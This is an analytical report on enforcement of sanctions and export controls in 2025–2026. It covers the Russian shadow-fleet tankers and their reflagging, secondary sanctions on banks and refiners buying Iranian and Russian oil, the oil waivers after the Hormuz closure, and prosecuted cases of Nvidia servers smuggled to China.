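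While the United States was pursuing the tanker *Bella 1*, the ship took Russian registration and the name *Marinera*, and Russia sent military forces to protect it. American forces boarded it anyway, with British support. The American and British governments argued that a ship could not change its nationality during a pursuit.

On 25 March 2026 Britain gave its forces wider authority to board shadow tankers. On 14 June they intercepted the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel, the first operation of this kind led by Britain, according to gCaptain's *British Forces Intercept Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). In September British authorities were still trying to prove that the ship's Cameroonian flag was false. Five months after the boarding, the *Smyrtos* was still the only shadow tanker Britain had stopped, according to a parliamentary answer reported in FleetLeaks' *Smyrtos Remains Only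 Shadow Fleet Tanker Stopped by UK* (2026).

### Russia's answer: its own flag

Until 2025, Russia kept the shadow fleet off its own registry, which let it deny any link to the ships. Then it began registering them. Wickenden found that the number of Russian-flagged ships in the fleet rose from 20 in October 2025 to 62 a year later, and their share of the fleet's deliveries rose from 6% to 47%. Over the same year, the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 112 to 40, and by October 2026 they carried only 3% of deliveries.

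According to Petrenko and colleagues, 18 of the 82 Russian-flagged tankers exporting oil in early 2026 had previously used false flags, and only 17 had flown the Russian flag since before 2022. Until 2025 most Russian-flagged exporters were small tankers, but by early 2026 almost half were larger ships of the kind that carry crude to Asia. Many also had new managers. The Russian-flagged group's oil was carried mostly (61%) by six companies that run former Sovcomflot tankers, which changed hands after the United States sanctioned Sovcomflot in February 2024.

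RUSI observed that registrations had slowed after January 2026 and thought Russia was unlikely to put most of the fleet under its flag. But 86 more ships joined the Russian register between the start of July and early October, the fastest rate so far, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). Russia has also begun to move tankers in groups. A large group passed through the English Channel on 19 and 20 September, as the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) describes.

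RUSI and ICDS agree that the Russian flag makes boarding much harder. A navy that stops a Russian-registered tanker cannot argue that the ship is stateless, and it risks a confrontation with the Russian military. RUSI adds that such ships need Western insurance or finance even less, so a full ban on maritime services would affect them less.

ICDS nevertheless sees a long-term gain for Europe, because Russia is now responsible for ships it used to disown, including for their safety and any oil they spill. ICDS argues that Europe should keep up the pressure even if more tankers join the Russian register as a result.

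So far this gain looks smaller than the loss. Petrenko and colleagues could identify insurers for only 30 of the 81 Russian-flagged shadow tankers, and all of those insurers were Russian, so the ships may be no better covered than before. Enforcers already knew which ships to target, because 71 of the 82 Russian-flagged tankers were on at least one sanctions list. The loss is that almost half of the shadow fleet's oil now travels on ships that European navies cannot easily stop. Reflagging also weakens a proposal by Brooks and colleagues to make states such as Panama, Liberia and Barbados police the ships on their registers. They estimated that strict enforcement could cut Russia's revenue from its Baltic ports by 14%, but it would not reach tankers registered in Russia.

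A Russian flag does not protect the companies that deal with the ship. In November 2026 the EU added 101 entities and 12 people to its sanctions list, including some that manage, finance or insure sanctioned tankers, such as Balance Insurance in Moscow (Schuler 2026, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*). The measures freeze the companies' assets in Europe and bar European firms from dealing with them, but losing access to dollars would hurt a manager in Dubai more.

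In October 2026 the United States began to let investors apply to buy sanctioned tankers and return them to lawful trade. The Treasury decides on each ship separately, according to FleetLeaks' *US Opens Approval Route for Sanctioned Tankers to Rejoin Legal Oil Trades* (2026). Washington wanted to relieve a shortage of tankers, but a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst pointed out in FleetLeaks' *US Lifting Sanctions on 'Dark Fleet' Not Expected to Solve Tanker Crisis* (2026) that many of these ships were already working in Russian, Iranian or other restricted trades. If Russia's shippers sold some of their tankers, they would have fewer left, unless they used the money to buy replacements.

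## Sanctions on Iranian and Russian oil sellers, their buyers and banks

The United States can sanction the companies behind a cargo as well as the tanker that carries it. When it sanctions a seller, the direct ban on dealing with that seller applies only to Americans. As with tankers, the effect abroad comes from the threat of secondary sanctions. A refinery in India or a bank in Dubai has to decide whether a cargo is worth the risk of being sanctioned.

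### Why a foreign bank obeys American law

If an Indian refinery buys a $50 million cargo in dollars, its bank in Mumbai pays from a correspondent account, which is a dollar account it holds at a bank in New York. The New York bank moves the $50 million to a similar account held by the seller's bank, also in New York. American law applies because both accounts are in the United States, and the New York bank must freeze the payment if the seller is on the sanctions list. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for sending payments through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

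If a refinery pays for the oil in yuan or dirhams, the payment doesn't pass through a bank in New York. Secondary sanctions are meant for this case. The U.S. Treasury can forbid American banks to keep a correspondent account for the foreign bank that handles the payment, or freeze that bank's U.S. assets, even though no American took part in the oil deal.

Most banks would lose far more if the Treasury cut off their dollar business than if they stopped handling payments for Russian oil. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from the oil payments and $500 million from business that needs dollars. The oil payments are worth keeping only if the yearly chance of losing the dollar business is below 0.4%. Few banks can be that sure, so the Treasury seldom has to carry out the threat. But a bank that earns only $1 million a year from dollar business can ignore the threat, because it would lose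 less than the oil payments bring in.

China went on paying for Iranian oil through Bank of Kunlun, which a state oil company controls, after the US Treasury cut the bank off from American banks in 2012 because of its Iranian business. Larger Chinese banks could therefore stay out of the trade. Sanctions also threaten some refineries less than others. Unlike Reliance, which does business worldwide, an independent refinery in Shandong, where most of China's small "teapot" refineries are, can buy its crude in yuan and sell its diesel to Chinese lorry drivers.

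A government can forbid its companies to comply with foreign sanctions, but the ban has little effect on companies that need dollars. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU made it illegal for European companies to obey them. The French oil company Total still left its Iranian gas project, because American banks took part in most of Total's financing.

### Iran's exports since 2018

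President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil that November. The United States gave temporary exceptions to eight of Iran's customers, including China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, but ended them in May 2019. India, which had been Iran's second-largest customer, stopped buying, as did Japan and South Korea.

The annual averages below are rounded. They are close to the series that OPEC publishes, except for 2025, which rests on tanker tracking.

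| Year | Iran's crude exports, million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 1.9 |
| 2019 | 0.7 |
| 2020 | 0.4 |
| 2021 | 0.8 |
| 2022 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | about 1.6 |

Estimates of Iran's oil exports during the sanctions years are uncertain because Iran has reasons to hide its sales. Analysts track its tankers much as they track Russia's, following them from Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, often to waters off Malaysia, where the oil is transferred to other ships. Chinese customs data have shown almost no Iranian crude since 2022, but more crude from Malaysia than Malaysia produces. Analysts also disagree about whether to include condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas, and about when to count oil that waits at sea for a buyer. For 2020, some estimates were nearly twice as high as others.

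Most of the fall came in 2019, before the pandemic cut world oil demand, so the sanctions are the best explanation. They worked because nearly all of Iran's customers were large companies that did business in the United States or countries that did not want a dispute with Washington.

The Treasury also sanctioned some Chinese companies, and sanctioning a large one disrupted oil shipping. In September 2019 it sanctioned two tanker companies belonging to Cosco, the Chinese state shipping group, for carrying Iranian oil. Oil companies around the world stopped hiring Cosco tankers, and freight rates rose several-fold within weeks. In January 2020 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on one of the two.

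Iran's oil exports recovered through sales to China's small independent refineries, known as teapots. Iran offered them a discount and accepted yuan, and small banks handled the payments. By 2025 China was buying most of Iran's oil exports. The Biden administration sanctioned traders and tankers in this trade but none of the refineries.

The second Trump administration began to sanction Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil on 20 March 2025, starting with Shandong Shouguang Luqing Petrochemical. Shandong Shengxing Chemical followed in April, Hebei Xinhai Chemical in May and Shandong Jincheng Petrochemical in October. The Treasury also sanctioned several port terminals that had received Iranian crude. The refineries lost some of their bank credit, had trouble getting crude delivered and began to sell fuel under other names. Terminals were a more sensitive target because larger companies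 use them too. When the Treasury sanctioned one at Rizhao, its part-owner, the state oil company Sinopec, had to send tankers elsewhere.

Iran's exports in 2025 were nevertheless about as high as in 2024, but traders put the discount on Iranian crude in China at about $3 a barrel in the spring and $8 or more by the end of the year. On 1.6 million barrels a day, an extra $5 discount costs Iran about $3 billion a year. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, names the Hengli Group as the main importer. Hengli's refinery at Dalian can process about 400,000 barrels a day, as much as a large refinery in the West.

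The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran and Russia. Its *Winning the Race of the Red Queen* (2025) argues that governments adapt to repeated sanctions as bacteria adapt to antibiotics. It considers secondary sanctions harder to evade than direct ones and recommends that Washington use them early, above all against banks and middlemen in China, Turkey and Central Asia. The fall in Iran's exports in 2019 supports this, but exports then quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, with secondary sanctions in force the whole time. FDD would reply that Washington enforced them badly, and it did leave the refineries alone until 2025. But when Washington began targeting the refineries that year, Iran received a lower price for its oil, with no visible fall in export volume.

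In 2026, during the war with Iran, a U.S. military blockade stopped the Iranian oil trade. In August the United States also began a sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast, which covered companies, people and ships, according to Mr. Sanctions' *State Department Press Release and Fact Sheet* (2026). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* stated that no Iranian oil was then at sea outside the blockade. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to lift sanctions on Chinese firms, citizens* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions on Chinese companies improper interference in normal trade and demanded that the United States lift them.

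### The threat to Russia's banks abroad

For almost two years after the invasion of Ukraine, the United States rarely used secondary sanctions against banks that served Russia. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order under which any foreign bank could lose its American correspondent accounts if it handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the definition of that industry to include nearly every Russian company and bank it had sanctioned under its main Russia programme.

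Banks reacted before the Treasury had punished any of them. Chinese, Turkish and Emirati banks asked for more documents, held payments for weeks or sent them back. Turkey's exports to Russia in February 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. Russian oil companies waited weeks and sometimes months for their money, even though the order did not target oil and a separate licence allowed energy payments through sanctioned Russian banks until March 2025. A bank in Dubai cannot easily tell whether a Russian customer also supplies the army, so refusing the payment is safest.

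Russian importers and their suppliers found other channels. They used small regional banks in China, paid agents a commission to move money, or offset what they owed against what others owed them. The order made Russian trade slower and more expensive, but Russia's oil exports did not collapse in 2024. The Treasury achieved this with little effort, since it did not need to act against a foreign bank until January 2025, when it sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan.

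### Rosneft and Lukoil, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, which had together sold about half of Russia's seaborne crude. Customers had until 21 November to finish their business with the two companies. India's large private refiner cut its purchases soon afterwards. The KSE Institute's monthly *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for December, the first full month after the deadline. The table also includes the October discount from S&P Global and the December discount from *U.S. lifts sanctions on Russian oil already loaded onto tankers* (McHugh, 2026).

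| Measure | Before | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Urals discount to Brent at Russian ports | $12.3 in October | about $25 |
| Urals price at the Baltic port of Primorsk | about $43.5 in November | $37.6 |
| Seaborne exports of crude and products | November level | 15% higher |
| Oil export revenue | about $11.1 billion in November | $11.4 billion |
| Share of Rosneft and Lukoil in crude exports | 51% in 2023–24 | 19% |

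The discount on Russian crude doubled in two months. McHugh, writing for the Associated Press, reports that buyers in China and India wanted the extra discount to cover the risk of American penalties, the trouble of hiding the oil's origin, and the need to work around banks that refused to handle the payments. About 2.3 million barrels a day of crude left Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports in December. An extra discount of $12.7 a barrel on that oil cost Russia roughly $900 million in the month, compared with total crude revenue of $6.8 billion. Some of the $900 million probably had other causes, since the EU was about to ban fuel made from Russian crude, and oil was plentiful that winter, which helps buyers bargain.

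Export volume was 15% higher than in November and 11% higher than a year before, so revenue was slightly above November's despite the lower price. However, these figures count oil that left Russian ports, and some of it may not have had a buyer. In mid-January, Dodonov and colleagues could not yet tell where 1.05 million barrels a day of December's crude, more than a quarter of the total, was going.

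Rosneft and Lukoil kept pumping oil. Little-known companies such as Redwood Global Supply, RusExport and MorExport sold 29% of Russia's crude in December, and much of this was probably Rosneft's and Lukoil's oil under a different name. An Indian bank that checks the seller against the American sanctions list finds no match, though it may well suspect where the oil came from, and part of the larger discount reflects that suspicion. If the Treasury lists one of these companies, its owners can cheaply register another, much as shipowners change flags.

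Washington also softened the sanctions on Lukoil, which has filling stations and refineries in many countries. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that one licence keeps Lukoil's foreign filling stations open to protect their customers. Another lets buyers negotiate for the company's international business. *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027* (Lester, 2026) reported in October that the Treasury had extended both.

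How long the effect on price would have lasted is impossible to know, because the war with Iran began four months after the announcement.

### The closure of Hormuz and the waivers

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war, Brent cost $72.87 a barrel. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. After Iran closed the strait, Brent rose above $100 within two weeks and later above $120. Gulf producers ran out of storage and cut their output by about 10 million barrels a day. Vigil (2026), in *Trump Gambled by Easing Oil Sanctions on Iran and Russia*, calls this the largest disruption of oil supply in history.

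The Treasury responded with general licences, which suspend a sanction for everyone who meets their terms:

| Licence | Issued in 2026 | Oil it covered | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 5 March | Russian crude at sea, for Indian buyers | after 30 days |
| 134 and 134A | 12 and 19 March | Russian oil loaded by 12 March | 11 April |
| U | 20 March | Iranian oil loaded by 20 March | 19 April |
| 134B | April | Russian oil already loaded | 16 May |
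| 134C | 18 May | Russian oil loaded by 17 April | 17 June |
| 135 | 9 October | Russian diesel, whenever loaded | 7 April 2027 |

The licences also applied to sanctioned tankers (Oil & Gas Journal, *US eases oil sanctions on Russia to curb spiking fuel prices*, 2026). Licence 134A set no limit on price or payment and did not require anyone to report a sale. Vigil, a former Treasury sanctions adviser, concludes that the licence suspended the price cap for Americans who handled these cargoes.

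Each renewal mattered less than the one before. A tanker takes about five weeks from the Baltic to India, so most oil loaded by 17 April would have arrived before the end of May. Licence 134C, which gCaptain (2026) describes as largely a rollover of 134B, therefore mainly helped sellers who still had unsold cargoes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was meant for the most vulnerable countries. The Moscow Times reported that Trump said at the G7 summit, the day before the licence lapsed, that sanctions could soon return "because the oil is now flowing" through the strait.

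By October the calm had ended, with Iranian forces attacking tankers in the strait almost daily and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, striking Saudi energy plants. This time the Treasury did not renew the licence for crude but issued one for diesel. Unlike its predecessors, OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026) covers fuel that Russia has yet to produce. It also allows imports into the United States, and excludes only payments from American accounts belonging to Russia's central bank, finance ministry or sovereign wealth fund. The licence has had little effect so far. Trump and President Putin had agreed on more than 300,000 tonnes of Russian diesel for American and other markets, but Wickenden found that none had reached an American port by the end of October, and Russia still restricts diesel exports.

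### World prices and weaker enforcement

In October 2026 Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels, including gas and coal, the most since December 2022, according to Wickenden. The International Energy Agency put oil revenue alone at $21.2 billion for the month, about 65% more than a year earlier and the highest since May (gCaptain's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026)).

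A month's oil revenue can be written as:

revenue = days × volume × (world price − gap)

The gap is the difference between the world price and what Russia receives. The IEA's figures imply that exports fell from about 7.4 million barrels a day in October 2025 to 6.8 million a year later, while the average receipt rose from about $56 to $100 a barrel. Brent averaged about $65 in October 2025. For October 2026, KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026) gives an average Russian price of $102.7 and a discount of $22.3, so the benchmark must have been about $125. These numbers divide the increase as follows:

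| Change between October 2025 and October 2026 | Effect on monthly revenue |
|---|---|
| World price up by about $60 a barrel | +$12.7 billion |
| Gap wider by about $16 a barrel | −$3.4 billion |
| Volume down by about 0.5 million barrels a day | −$0.9 billion |
| Total | +$8.4 billion |

The higher world price more than accounts for the increase, since export volume fell. Ukrainian drones had damaged Russian refineries, which cut exports of refined products by about a third, while crude exports rose 4%.

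Freight probably accounts for most of the wider gap between Urals and Brent prices, so the gap is weaker evidence of stricter enforcement than it appears. In September, shipping a barrel of Urals cost about $20 to China and about $2 less to India (Voloshin's *Holding its ground* (2026)). A year earlier, freight, insurance and middlemen together had cost about $9 a barrel to India. In the first week of November, Urals sold for $31 to $33 below Brent at Russia's western ports, the widest discount since April 2023, yet Russian crude for delivery to western India was only $2.25 below Brent (The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026)). The difference, almost $30 a barrel, went to whoever moved the oil, which may include companies with Russian owners.

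Indian refiners, then, had almost stopped demanding a discount for the risk of sanctions. In November 2025, just after the announcement about Rosneft and Lukoil, the discount was about $7 a barrel. If stricter enforcement had restored that discount on every barrel of crude, Russia would have lost about $1.2 billion in October 2026. This is a rough measure of what weaker enforcement was worth to Russia, and probably too high, because refiners short of Gulf oil would have paid more for Russian crude even if the sanctions had been fully enforced.

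The figure is much larger if the discount is assumed to be a percentage of the oil price rather than a fixed sum per barrel. In December 2025 the port discount was about 40% of the Brent price. At that percentage, the discount in October 2026 would have been $50 instead of $22, and Russia would have earned nearly $6 billion less. The choice between the two assumptions depends on whether buyers' fear grows with the price of oil. A fixed sum seems the better guide, because the dollar business a bank risks losing has nothing to do with the oil price, and freight does not double when Brent does. Even the larger figure is less than half of the effect of the world price.

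The waivers for crude cannot have contributed directly, since the last one had lapsed four months earlier. Between early October and early November, Brent fell by about $35 and Urals at the western ports dropped from $91–92 to about $64, as Charter'97's *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (2026) reported. No government had tightened its sanctions on crude in the meantime.

Russia's budget gained much less than its oil exporters. When world prices rise, the government pays refiners more to keep selling fuel cheaply at home, and KSE Institute puts these and other reimbursements at about 580 billion roubles in October. Over the first ten months of 2026, the budget's oil and gas revenue was 14% lower than a year earlier. Judging the sanctions by how much money Russia has for the war means looking at this revenue as well as at exports.

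### The argument over the waivers

The argument for the waivers was that oil already at sea could reach refineries quickly. International Energy Agency members had agreed on 11 March to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, but ClearView Energy Partners noted that this oil could take weeks to arrive. Bessent put the amount already at sea at about 130 million barrels of Russian oil and 140 million of Iranian. He called the Russian waiver "narrowly tailored" and said the Kremlin would gain little from it, because it collects most of its oil revenue as a tax when the oil leaves the ground.

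Simone Tagliapietra of the think tank Bruegel expected a small increase in supply and slightly lower prices. Sergei Aleksashenko, a former deputy head of Russia's central bank, told McHugh that Russia's budget would not gain much, since Russia would have sold the oil anyway with the strait closed.

Critics saw the waivers as a gift to two hostile governments. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the Russian licence alone could bring Moscow about $10 billion. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said six of the G7's members had told Trump it was the wrong signal. Vigil argues that the waivers turned Russia and Iran from price-takers into price-setters. Indian refiners agreed to buy about 60 million barrels of Russian oil at $5 to $15 above Brent, and Iranian sellers, expecting better prices, withdrew their offers once Bessent hinted at sanctions relief.

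Both sides' estimates are too high. Zelenskyy's $10 billion is about the full value of 125 million barrels at $80 each, so it is right only if nobody would have bought any of the oil without the licence. Vigil cites a *Financial Times* estimate of $150 million in additional revenue a day, which is nearly $40 for each barrel of crude that Russia exports by sea. That is close to the entire rise in the Urals price since December, and most of that rise came from the war. If the licence narrowed the discount by $10 on 125 million barrels, Russia gained about $1.25 billion.

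Bessent's count has the same fault. Russia exports more than 5 million barrels a day on voyages of up to five weeks, so it always has about 100 million barrels at sea, most of them already on their way to customers. Vigil makes the same objection about Iran's 140 million. The licences must have freed only a fraction of the 270 million barrels, and the world uses about 100 million a day.

Bessent's two main claims are also hard to reconcile. If sanctions had been keeping the oil from buyers, the licence added supply but also gave Russia extra money. If the oil would have sold anyway, neither Russia nor motorists gained much. The tax argument is also weaker than it sounds. Voloshin explains that Russia's extraction tax depends on the average price of Urals, so anything that narrows the discount raises the tax on the oil Russia pumps next.

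Vigil's strongest evidence against the waivers is that oil prices kept rising, but this does not prove that the waivers failed. Gulf output had fallen by 10 million barrels a day, which no licence for cargoes already at sea could have offset. Prices might have risen slightly more without the waivers.

The more lasting damage is to the threat of sanctions, which works only while banks and refineries believe it. A refiner that turned down Rosneft's oil in December 2025 gave up a discount of $7 or more, and three months later its competitors could buy the same oil with Washington's permission. Licensed sales of AI chips to China are a comparable loosening, and they also give buyers reason to think a restriction may not last. The administration has sent mixed signals since then. On 18 September 2026 Trump signed the Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which allows tariffs of up to 100% on countries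 that import Russian oil or gas, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026). The act gives the president a legal basis for such tariffs, which the Supreme Court had ruled in February that he lacked. Three weeks after he signed it, the Treasury licensed the trade in Russian diesel.

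## Nvidia servers smuggled to China

It is illegal for anyone to send a banned Nvidia server to China without a licence, but an Indian refiner can lawfully pay any price for Russian crude if it avoids coalition services. The United States has therefore fought chip smuggling mainly with criminal charges and the Russian oil trade mainly with sanctions lists. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American cases, and prosecutors in Taiwan have brought another. The court papers describe the methods in detail, but much of this is still only the prosecutors' account.

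### Front companies and false labels

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property sale. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its owners used it to buy Nvidia chips from an electronics dealer in Alabama. Sales between American companies need no export licence, so the purchases looked ordinary. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly sent 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 newer H200s. The group had received $3.89 million from China. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported that the local US Attorney, Greg Kehoe, asked why "a realty company from Tampa" was sending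 such chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors also charged the dealer as a member of the conspiracy.

Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in Houston in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s within eight months, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Dennis (2026) reports in *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* that Hsu falsified the shipping papers and that some boxes were labeled "adapter modules". The plea agreement indicates that 1,776 chips reached China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. At $37,500 each, an eighth of the price of a complete H100 server, those chips would be worth about $67 million, so much of the $160 million in hardware may never have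 reached China.

A complaint against Fanyue Gong in the Houston investigation alleges that his workers removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses and replaced them with the name of an invented company, SANDKYAN. The export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. The relabelling is the investigation's best-known detail, but Hsu's plea does not cover it. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed that the inspectors should be told not to mention China.

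In October 2026 the Justice Department charged Greg Lui, the operator of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, with sending $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer*, 2026). The servers allegedly went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. The remaining American case concerns another Californian company, ALX Solutions. Epoch AI attributes about 1,600 H100s to it.

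In these schemes, a front company buys the chips, the paperwork lists a plausible destination in Southeast Asia, and someone there sends the chips on to China. Malaysia and Singapore have many real data centres, and exporting these chips there required no licence at the time, though BIS announced in November 2026 that exports to them and three other countries would need one. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes. The illegal leg starts at a foreign port, where American customs officers cannot open the boxes.

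Trade statistics are an independent sign of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could account for the $3.2 billion gap, because a Malaysian exporter has to hide the shipment but a Chinese importer does not, since selling the chips inside China is legal. But two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a free port.

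The profits from smuggling servers are large. In one case in Epoch AI's collection, dealers sold servers that cost about $50 million for $103 million, a gain of 106%. In another, dealers sold servers that cost $180 million for $230 million, a gain of 28%. By comparison, the trader at Kozmino who lied about the price of oil gained about $13 on a $60 barrel, or 22%.

### The Super Micro audit

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro's co-founder and board member Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang, and a broker, Willy Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for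 its own use, and a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a value on the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. They also say in the indictment that most of Company-1's servers went there. The rush came before new export rules due on 13 May. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* that Liaw wrote to a Company-1 executive, "Let us run fast before May 13!"

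Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, but Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor in late 2024 and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 appeared to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. The holds suggest that compliance staff noticed the problem but lacked the authority to stop the sales, although an outside expert told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently missed the scheme.

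A stricter audit followed in August 2025. The real servers had already gone to China, so the group allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working copies in Super Micro boxes. Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift drivers and a shuttle bus to their hotel. During the audit, a member of Super Micro's compliance staff was away at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

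In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to check the same purchases. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen the glue on serial-number stickers so they could move the stickers to other boxes and machines. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm. The indictment followed three months later, so BIS may already have been suspicious.

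The figure of 2,107 may well have been an accurate count of boxes. Company-1 chose the warehouses, knew when the auditors were coming and supplied the people who showed them round. The auditors could compare stickers with a list, but a matching sticker did not establish that the right machine was under it. Shipping analysts cannot rely on the position a tanker broadcasts either, so they check it against satellite images, which the crew cannot alter.

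Inspectors could have used evidence that Company-1 did not control. Dummy servers cannot run, so an inspector who switched on randomly chosen servers and read the chips' electronic serial numbers would have exposed the fraud at the first dummy. A small team could do this. Testing 30 random servers would have a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy even if only a tenth of the stock were fake (1 − 0.9³⁰), whereas counting all 2,107 servers at two minutes each would take 70 hours.

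Electricity supply is another way to check whether servers are where a buyer claims. A server with eight B200s, one of the models in the indictment, uses up to about 14 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need about 30 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. A call to the landlord or the power company would have tested the false leases. The warehouses were also suspicious, because a customer who needs computing power does not usually leave hundreds of millions of dollars of servers in boxes.

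### The Taiwanese indictment

Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that the people responsible for checking the buyer took part in the deception. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), buyers of the most advanced servers in Taiwan must be on an Nvidia whitelist, name the end user and promise not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, Nvidia and Super Micro staff must also inspect the site.

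Flying Tiger Technology ordered 130 servers with B300 chips, supposedly to install them at Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator that did not have the electricity or bandwidth for them. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly told Nvidia that the verification was complete, and Super Micro agreed to the sale.

Chinese buyers received 74 of the servers, 50 of them through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56. The head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, made more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 for each server delivered. In August 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted eight people, including the Nvidia manager, two Super Micro sales managers and a project manager at Chief Telecom. The charges are breach of trust and forgery, so prosecutors are treating Nvidia and Super Micro largely as victims of their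 own employees.

### What defendants have admitted

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Case | What allegedly moved | Admitted or only alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, plus two shipments that agents stopped | Alleged in an indictment of November 2025 |
| Houston, Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, including attempts | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty |
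| Houston, relabelled chips | Chips under the SANDKYAN name | Alleged against Gong; Yuan faces a related charge |
| California, Earthmade | $300 million of servers | Alleged since October 2026 |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1, at least $510 million of it diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang is at large |
| Taiwan, Flying Tiger | 74 servers | Alleged in an indictment of August 2026 |

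Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. His plea makes the core of the diversion scheme much harder to dispute, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, and Sun is due to be sentenced that September. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that none of its current top managers had known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

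EconoTimes also reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of the five American cases, so some of the allegations may never be proved.

### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a 2023 study by the think tank IAPS, found that the trade was still limited but might grow. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2023) estimated that, in the best case for smugglers, about 4% of the world's AI chips could be smuggled to China in 2025.

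CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It modeled two routes, one in which shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and another in which smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order in bulk and send part of the order on to China. Running the model on thousands of random combinations of plausible inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, gave results from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. As a separate check, the researchers found 132 offers of banned chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers may have exaggerated.

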